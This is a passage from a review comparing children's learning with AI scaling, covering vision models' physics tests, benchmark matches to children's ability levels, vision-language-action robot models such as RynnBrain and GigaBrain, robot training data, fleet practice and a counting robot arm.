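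They applied both methods to a V-JEPA model they had trained on children's head-camera videos. Early in training, the methods disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. By the end, the methods agreed on about 89%, but the model's accuracy on those pairs was still close to 50%, or chance. On another set, its accuracy reached only the mid-50s. Aw and colleagues' pixel-predicting network did much better on its own physics tests, but those were different and probably easier.

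The choice of method can change whether scale appears to help. On whether objects persist as they move, the small model trained on three children's recordings scored about 80% by the usual method, while a V-JEPA model about seven times as large, trained on far more video, scored 68%. In the marked areas, the small model scored 54% and the large one 73%. However, none of the four models tested reached 50% on whether a moving object keeps its direction.

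Prediction error also has a basic weakness as a measure of surprise, because a physically impossible event can produce little of it. When a ball vanishes, for instance, the empty space it leaves is easy to predict. In one example, three of the models had higher prediction error on the possible video than on the impossible one, perhaps because the possible video contained motion that the other lacked.

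### Whether models follow a child's order

Children generally learn to reason about simple physical situations before they learn more abstract skills. According to Luo and colleagues, psychologists still accept this broad order, though they have largely given up Piaget's sharply separated stages because they couldn't agree on the ages for each stage.

Li and colleagues found that models did best on the abilities that Piaget's scheme puts last, nearly the reverse of the order in children. Models that were good at keeping track of hidden objects were not much more likely to be good at the later abilities, so the later abilities don't seem to build on the earlier ones as they do in children. However, the ordering is debatable, because it places tool use in the last stage even though toddlers use spoons. The comparison also covers finished models, whose performance doesn't show what they learned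 first.

LEVANTE-bench allows a closer comparison because it records which wrong answers children choose. Its tests give harder questions to children who are doing well, so Tan and colleagues couldn't simply count correct answers. They estimated each child's ability, θ, and each question's difficulty, δ, from a formula whose basic form is

P(correct) = e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ))

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance. The full formula also allows for guessing. The researchers grouped children by ability and measured how closely each model's answers matched those of each group.

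In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people's beliefs, small models' answers resembled those of less able children, who were often younger, and larger models' answers were more like those of children with higher ability. Vocabulary and abstract patterns showed no such trend. Scaling therefore seems to reproduce only part of children's development. Even in mathematics, children had the most trouble with multiplication and fractions, while models had the most trouble counting things in a picture, which children learn years before fractions.

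Testing one model repeatedly during training would directly show the order in which it acquires abilities. This would require intermediate versions of the model, and Tan and colleagues know of no prominent family of vision-language models whose developer has released them.

### Missing concepts, weak images or unsuitable tests

Chen and colleagues attribute models' failures on BabyVision to a "verbalization bottleneck". They think a model translates a picture into something like language before it reasons, and so loses details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. If the main obstacle were having to answer in words, models should do better when they draw the answer. The researchers tested this with image generators, and the best one, Nano Banana Pro, solved none of the mazes and traced none of the tangled lines correctly. The generators may have failed because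 they draw inaccurately, but the result doesn't support the idea that models can follow the lines and only fail to describe them.

Wang and colleagues suspect that models struggle to follow lines because they divide an image into square patches, which cuts a continuous line into pieces. This could explain why closer inspection helped models a lot with comparing shapes but only a little with following lines. A sharper view supplies missing detail, but the model still has to join the pieces in the right order. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by changing only the patches.

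The wording of a test can matter as much as the pictures. The smallest Qwen model in LEVANTE-bench scored between 48% and 84% on vocabulary, depending on the prompt. Li and colleagues raised accuracy by more than 6% by adding a short explanation of the concept being tested, which suggests that the models contained some relevant knowledge that the original prompts didn't always elicit. On mental rotation, new prompts changed the small Qwen model's score by only one point, so a missing skill or poor image encoding is a more likely cause of its errors than an unsuitable prompt.

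Distorted pictures test whether a learner's object recognition is brittle. In a 2023 study, Lukas Huber, Robert Geirhos and Felix Wichmann showed distorted photographs to children and to neural networks. Children aged four to six already did better than networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The children relied mainly on shape, while the networks relied more on texture. Networks trained on far larger collections have since matched adults on many distortions, so scale does reduce this brittleness, but it takes much more data than children need. In a 2025 study by Vladislav Ayzenberg and colleagues, models matched young children at recognising briefly shown, incomplete objects only after training on more examples than a child could have seen.

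## Whether learning with a body improves with scale

Children pick up, drop and chew the objects they learn to recognise, while most vision models learn only from pictures. Robots let researchers test whether physical experience matters and whether more of it helps. So far, robots have improved with more data and often with practice, but larger networks have helped less reliably. Learning to handle objects well still requires data from real bodies, but there is only a weak case that abstract ideas such as number need a body.

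### From an instruction to a movement

Most robot foundation models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers take a network already trained on pictures and text and train it further to produce movements. *RynnBrain 1.1* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Alibaba's DAMO Academy. It receives an instruction, such as to pour wine into a glass, along with camera images and the current state of the robot's joints, and produces a "chunk" of 32 small movements in a row.

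Each movement is a list of numbers, such as joint angles. The list has 81 places for arms, hands, torso and head, and each robot fills only the ones it needs. One robot with two arms and two jointed hands fills 54. Training ignores the empty places, so a single network can learn from robots with different bodies.

The network finds these numbers by a method called flow matching. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated movement with random noise, and the network learns which direction leads from the noise to the demonstration. In its usual form:

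a_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τa, with loss = ‖v_θ(a_τ, τ, o) − (a − ε)‖²

Here a is the demonstrated movement, ε is the noise, and τ, between 0 and 1, is the demonstration's share of the mixture. The network's inputs also include o, which is the images, instruction and joint state, and v_θ is the direction it predicts. If a person turned the robot's wrist to 0.6 and the noise is −0.4, then at τ = 0.5 the network receives 0.1 and should predict a direction of 1.0.

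After training, the robot has no demonstration to follow. The network starts from pure noise and adjusts it over several steps, in the directions it predicts, until it becomes a plausible movement. Different noise can lead to different movements, so a robot can go around a cup on the left or the right, whereas a network that predicted the average of the two would knock the cup over.

The robot looks again and starts predicting a new chunk after every five movements, before finishing the current one, so it can react if the glass slips. A separate program smooths the result into 200 commands a second.

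### Ten years of waking hours

Companies can copy text from the internet, but someone has to make most robot data. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GigaBrain-0.7*, list the physical data used to train a model from the company GigaAI:

| Source | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real robots of 16 types | 20,536 | 55% |
| People using handheld grippers with cameras | 8,252 | 22% |
| First-person video of people's hands at work | 2,862 | 8% |
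| Physics simulation | 1,454 | 4% |
| Video that a world model generated from real recordings | 4,153 | 11% |

The total is about 37,000 hours, which a child who is awake for ten hours a day reaches in about ten years. For text, the gap between models and children was at least tens of thousands to one, but here there is almost none. Supporters of scaling can fairly reply that robot learning has barely begun to scale. But a ten-year-old can do far more with those hours than fold clothes and sort fruit, and GigaBrain also learned from 272 million image-text examples.

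Real robots can't run faster than real time. People have to guide them and put the objects back after each attempt, and rare or dangerous situations are especially expensive to record. The recordings also need a lot of cleaning, because robots differ in joints, cameras and control signals. Patel's point about "grindable" work applies too, since nobody can crumple a shirt in exactly the same way for a thousand robots to practice on.

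*How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), which draws lessons from a robotics competition, concludes that trials on real robots are too expensive and too few to guide most development decisions. All the teams had the same data budget, and performance depended on more than network size and the number of demonstrations. Simple choices, such as filtering out poor demonstrations or picking the right saved version of a model, made a big difference.

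### Larger networks

RynnBrain 1.1, from July 2026, comes in versions with 2 billion, 9 billion and 122 billion parameters. Each started as a general Qwen3.5 model of the same size, then received "embodied" pretraining on pictures and videos labelled with objects, distances, paths and places to grip. Comparing each version with its original Qwen model shows how the effect of this training varies with scale.

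Li and colleagues report that both the Qwen and RynnBrain model families improved with size on general questions about physical scenes, and that the gap between them narrowed. Both also improved at locating things, but the largest Qwen model had a lower average score than the smallest RynnBrain model. On reasoning-heavy tests, RynnBrain's average score rose by 39% from the smallest version to the largest, while Qwen's fell by 39%. They conclude that embodied pretraining decides whether scale helps or hurts such reasoning.

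The table gives scores on five of the tests, with model sizes in the order 2, 9 and 122 billion.

| Test | What it asks for | Qwen3.5 | RynnBrain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSI | Combining several images of a scene | 28.3, 13.4, 9.2 | 40.5, 47.0, 52.0 |
| MindCube | Imagining a scene from another viewpoint | 37.5, 33.1, 30.8 | 61.7, 86.9, 89.6 |
| VSI-Bench | Spatial reasoning from video | 44.1, 61.0, 66.6 | 72.9, 74.9, 75.0 |
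| ERQA | Questions a robot might need to answer | 33.0, 41.5, 62.0 | 42.3, 47.5, 54.3 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | Pointing to a described place | 30.0, 37.3, 69.3 | 58.5, 67.2, 79.1 |

The third pattern is much less certain than it sounds. The reported percentages match the average of just two tests, MMSI and MindCube. If VSI-Bench were included, Qwen's average would hardly change with size (36.6 for the smallest model and 35.5 for the largest). MMSI's questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The largest Qwen model scored 9.2%, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer in a usable form. That score comes from the RynnBrain team's own test of a rival model. In the same team's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 10.4% on MindCube, well below the smallest Qwen model, which again looks more like a testing problem than a lack of ability.

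The claim about locating things has a similar weakness, because the RynnBrain team made four of the six tests. On the other two, the largest Qwen model did at least as well as the smallest RynnBrain.

On ERQA, embodied pretraining helped the two smaller models, but the largest Qwen model scored almost eight points higher than the RynnBrain model built from it. Gemini 3 Pro, a general model, scored 70.5. Specialised training on physical scenes clearly helps small models, and RynnBrain's scores mostly rise with size. But scaling up general models can sometimes close the gap, and the evidence that scaling makes them worse is weak.

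All of these tests consist of questions about pictures. To test movement, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a RynnBrain model and a Qwen model on the same demonstrations and had robots scatter petals, pour wine and pick up spatulas, with 20 attempts at each task. The RynnBrain robot succeeded in 52 of 60 attempts and the Qwen robot in 36. A single RynnBrain policy trained on several tasks and robots together succeeded in 55, which is too close to 52 to show that training on different robots together helped. The robots ran on one consumer graphics card, which is far too small for the 122-billion-parameter model, so the experiment didn't test whether the largest version would also move best.

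### More hours of robot data

GigaBrain-0.7, from August 2026, gives better evidence about the effect of more data than about the effect of a larger network. With the network unchanged, more training data consistently lowered the loss on held-out data. Ye and colleagues then trained models on increasingly large portions of the robot data and tested them on real robots. Success at handling fruit rose fairly smoothly with the amount of data, while success at folding crumpled clothes depended on it much more sharply. They describe the clothes-folding result as the emergence of a capability with scale.

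The sharp rise may have a simpler cause. Suppose more data gradually raises the chance of getting each step right from 80% to 95%. Success on a one-step task rises by the same amount, but success on a ten-step task, where every step must go right, rises from 11% to 60%. Folding a crumpled shirt takes many more steps than picking up an apple, so steady improvement in each step could look like a sudden new ability.

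Adding recordings of people to 3,000 hours of robot data also improved the results, and such recordings are much easier to collect. But the number of hours alone doesn't determine performance. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 trained on over 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings, yet it averaged 72% on six instruction-following tasks on one robot, while GigaBrain-0.7 averaged 92%. GigaAI chose and ran those tests, so the difference might be smaller in an independent comparison.

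GigaAI also tried three pretrained networks as the basis for its robot. The robot folded shirts 30% of the time with 3.5 billion total parameters, but never with 5 billion or 8.5 billion. The networks also differed in design and image resolution, so this isn't a fair test of size, but it does show that a larger model isn't automatically a better starting point for a robot.

### Practice at work

A robot's own attempts reveal mistakes that no demonstration contains. Ye and colleagues describe a typical way to learn from them. The robot first tries the task many times, and training gives more weight to stretches that went better than expected:

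advantage = reward actually earned − reward expected at that point

The robot then tries again, and a person takes over when it gets stuck. The person's correction becomes a training example for the situation in which the robot failed. The improved robot makes new mistakes, and the cycle repeats.

The best results come from a large group of robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots pooled their experience to improve one shared policy. Experts supervised the start of training, and after that the robots learned from their own attempts. The failure rate on packing phones dropped from about one in five to one in sixty. Across five tasks, the policy succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials, with 120 trials per task. The robots in these trials had supplied none of the training data, so the skill transferred directly from some machines to others, which isn't possible between children.

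Larger groups of robots generally learned more in the same amount of time, but each added robot also added more experience. The result shows that pooling practice works, but not that any one robot learns quickly from little practice. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) takes a similar approach, using reinforcement learning to improve a shared policy as the robots work.

Practice can also make a robot worse. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) trained a humanoid to put bags of crisps on shop shelves:

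| Training | Successes in 50 attempts | Seconds per bag | Most bags in a row without a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 16 | 24.3 | 4 |
| One round of practice | 21 | 22.4 | 1 |
| Two rounds of practice | 11 | 21.1 | 1 |

The first gain is small enough to be luck, but the later drop probably isn't. The robot kept getting faster even as it failed more often, and after practising it couldn't shelve two bags in a row without help. *HELP* (2026) reported better results from repeated practice. In the three tasks that had two rounds, the first round made the robots more reliable but slower, and the second improved both.

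Human help doesn't always provide a good example. *ROVE* (2026) notes that when a person takes control of a humanoid, their position may not match the robot's, so the recording starts with awkward adjustments. Its method is meant to learn from the recovery without copying those adjustments. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), people deliberately steered the robot into failures to record how to get out of them. These staged failures may not have resembled the ones the robot had on its own, and the robot's final success rates were disappointing.

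GigaBrain gives some support to Sutskever's idea of a running estimate of how well things are going. It has a separate world model that predicts an image of the near future and estimates how much of the task is done. During training, each stretch of movement is labelled by whether progress went up. When the robot is later put to work, it always gets the "progress" label, which steers it towards movements that helped before. Without the predicted image or the progress estimate, the robot never managed to wrap a gift. It succeeded 20% of the time with the image, 60% with the estimate and 80% with both. Dupoux and colleagues would expect this kind of gain when a predictive system guides one that acts. On sorting cubes, success rose only from 40% to 55%, which could be chance because each test typically had 10 to 20 attempts.

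### Keeping old skills

Fleet robots mostly practise the same tasks over and over, so they have little chance to forget them. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) tested a harder case, in which real robots with one or two arms learned ten tasks in sequence. Ordinary fine-tuning caused severe forgetting. Replaying old examples largely prevented it and, with the same amount of computation, worked better than training on all the tasks together.

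Two months earlier, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) had reached a more optimistic conclusion. According to the ten-task study, earlier work on this question used simulations, which may explain part of the difference. Replay suits robot companies because they usually have their old recordings, but engineers must still store the recordings and decide when to use them.

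### One practice task is nearly as good as six

*EmbodiedCLBench*, from October 2026, tests whether agents can combine what they learn from simple household tasks to do harder ones. A basic task might be putting a cup on a table. An advanced task, such as tidying a room, combines actions from several kinds of basic task and takes at least 12 steps.

At each step the agents saw a picture from a household simulation and chose from a list of actions, rather than controlling a body. The researchers had worked out the result of every choice in advance, so an agent could pick up a cup by choosing that action, without having to grip it. The agents' weights were fixed, and their experience stayed in the context window as a full record or as written notes.

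Without practice, the agents completed about 10% of the 100 advanced tasks. After practicing on two related basic tasks, they completed more than 30%, and neither full records nor notes worked consistently better. The gain persisted on longer tasks. In one test, agents with a full record completed 32% of six-action tasks, compared with 4% for agents without practice.

More practice hardly helped, however. One basic task raised success from 8–10% to 28–40%, and going up to six brought no consistent further gain.

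The agents may mainly have learned how the simulation works. Each action takes three steps. To pick up a cup, for example, an agent must walk to it, look at it and then pick it up. An agent that learns this once can use it everywhere, so a second example adds little. Experienced agents chose impossible actions much less often, which fits this explanation. Agents also had at most three steps to spare, so one that wasted a few steps learning the rules would fail even if it understood the task. This looks more like the faster start that Qin and colleagues found in research agents than like a child's steady accumulation of skills.

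### A robot that learns to count

In the studies so far, engineers chose the robot's body, its tasks and the order of its training. Developmental robotics tries to let more of these change together, as they do in a child. A baby who learns to sit has both hands free to handle toys, and one who learns to crawl can decide which toy to go after. Each new ability creates new goals, and pursuing those goals builds further abilities. The baby's arms and legs also keep growing, so it has to adjust its old movements. Oudeyer's robot dog, which practised whatever it was getting better at, developed some of its own goals, but its body stayed the same.

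Other researchers in this field study one ability at a time. Earlier experiments gave humanoid robots pointing gestures or fingers to count with, and both helped them learn numbers. *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, April 2026) tested whether a much less human-like body would be enough. An industrial robot arm with a camera on its wrist visited up to ten balls one after another. A network trained on recordings of these visits learned to count the balls and to predict the arm's next position. For comparison, other networks learned from the images alone.

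| Network | 10% of the data | All the data |
|---|---|---|
| Images and movement | 90.1% | 100% |
| Images alone | 75.4% | 97.6% |
| Images and movement, with pretrained vision | 96.8% | 100% |
| Images alone, with pretrained vision | 60.6% | 91.6% |

The study's headline comparison is 96.8% against 60.6% for the images-only network, but pretraining on photographs had made that network worse. Without that pretraining, the gap was about 15 points, and with all the data the gap nearly disappeared.

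The network with movement learned one, then two, then three, and got almost nothing right on numbers it hadn't reached yet. Children go through similar stages, when they understand "two" but not yet "three". The network learned the numbers in the same order even when each pass through the data began with the largest ones, so the order of the examples alone doesn't explain the result. But small numbers were also more common in the data and took fewer steps to count, which may be enough to explain it. Random order worked best for training. Putting easy examples first didn't help, as with BabyLM's curricula.

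Shangguan and colleagues then shuffled the movement data so that the arm positions no longer matched the images. The network counted just as well (96.6% with pretrained vision). They conclude that having to predict movement improves learning even if the movements carry no useful information.

Memory could also explain the result, because the network with movement had a recurrent memory and the images-only networks did not. If the arm stops once at each ball, a network with a memory can count the stops. Training a recurrent network on the images alone would test this, but the reported comparisons don't include one. Without that test, the experiment shows that a simple robot arm can produce child-like stages, but not that having a body was the reason.

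### Is a body necessary?

Some researchers think abstract concepts have to develop from physical action. The counting robot is weak support for that view, because scrambled movements worked as well as real ones. Models without bodies have also learned mathematics, the rules of unfamiliar games, and how to judge depth and motion from video.

RynnBrain doesn't show that a body is necessary either. Its embodied pretraining used ordinary next-token prediction, with positions in the image written as tokens, and didn't involve moving a robot. Data about the physical world helped the network, but that data could come from other people's recordings.

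But the recordings that trained Aw and colleagues' network still depended on a child with a body, who decided where to look and what to pick up. The network benefited from those choices, and a passive learner may do well only because an active one gathered its data. This supports learning by acting, which doesn't always require a physical body. An agent can learn what causes what in a game or a simulation, as long as it can observe the consequences of its actions.

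The case for learning with a body is much stronger for physical skills. Descriptions of folding a shirt don't include exactly how hard to pull the cloth, and GigaBrain got noticeably better at folding when trained on more hours of real robot data. Simulated and generated recordings made up only 15% of its training hours. That share may grow as simulators improve, and robots could then learn more of these skills before handling real objects.

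A direct test would train two identical networks on the same recordings from one robot. One network would control the robot during recording, and the other would only receive the recordings. If the first learned more about objects the robot had never handled, the benefit would have to come from acting, because both networks had the same data.
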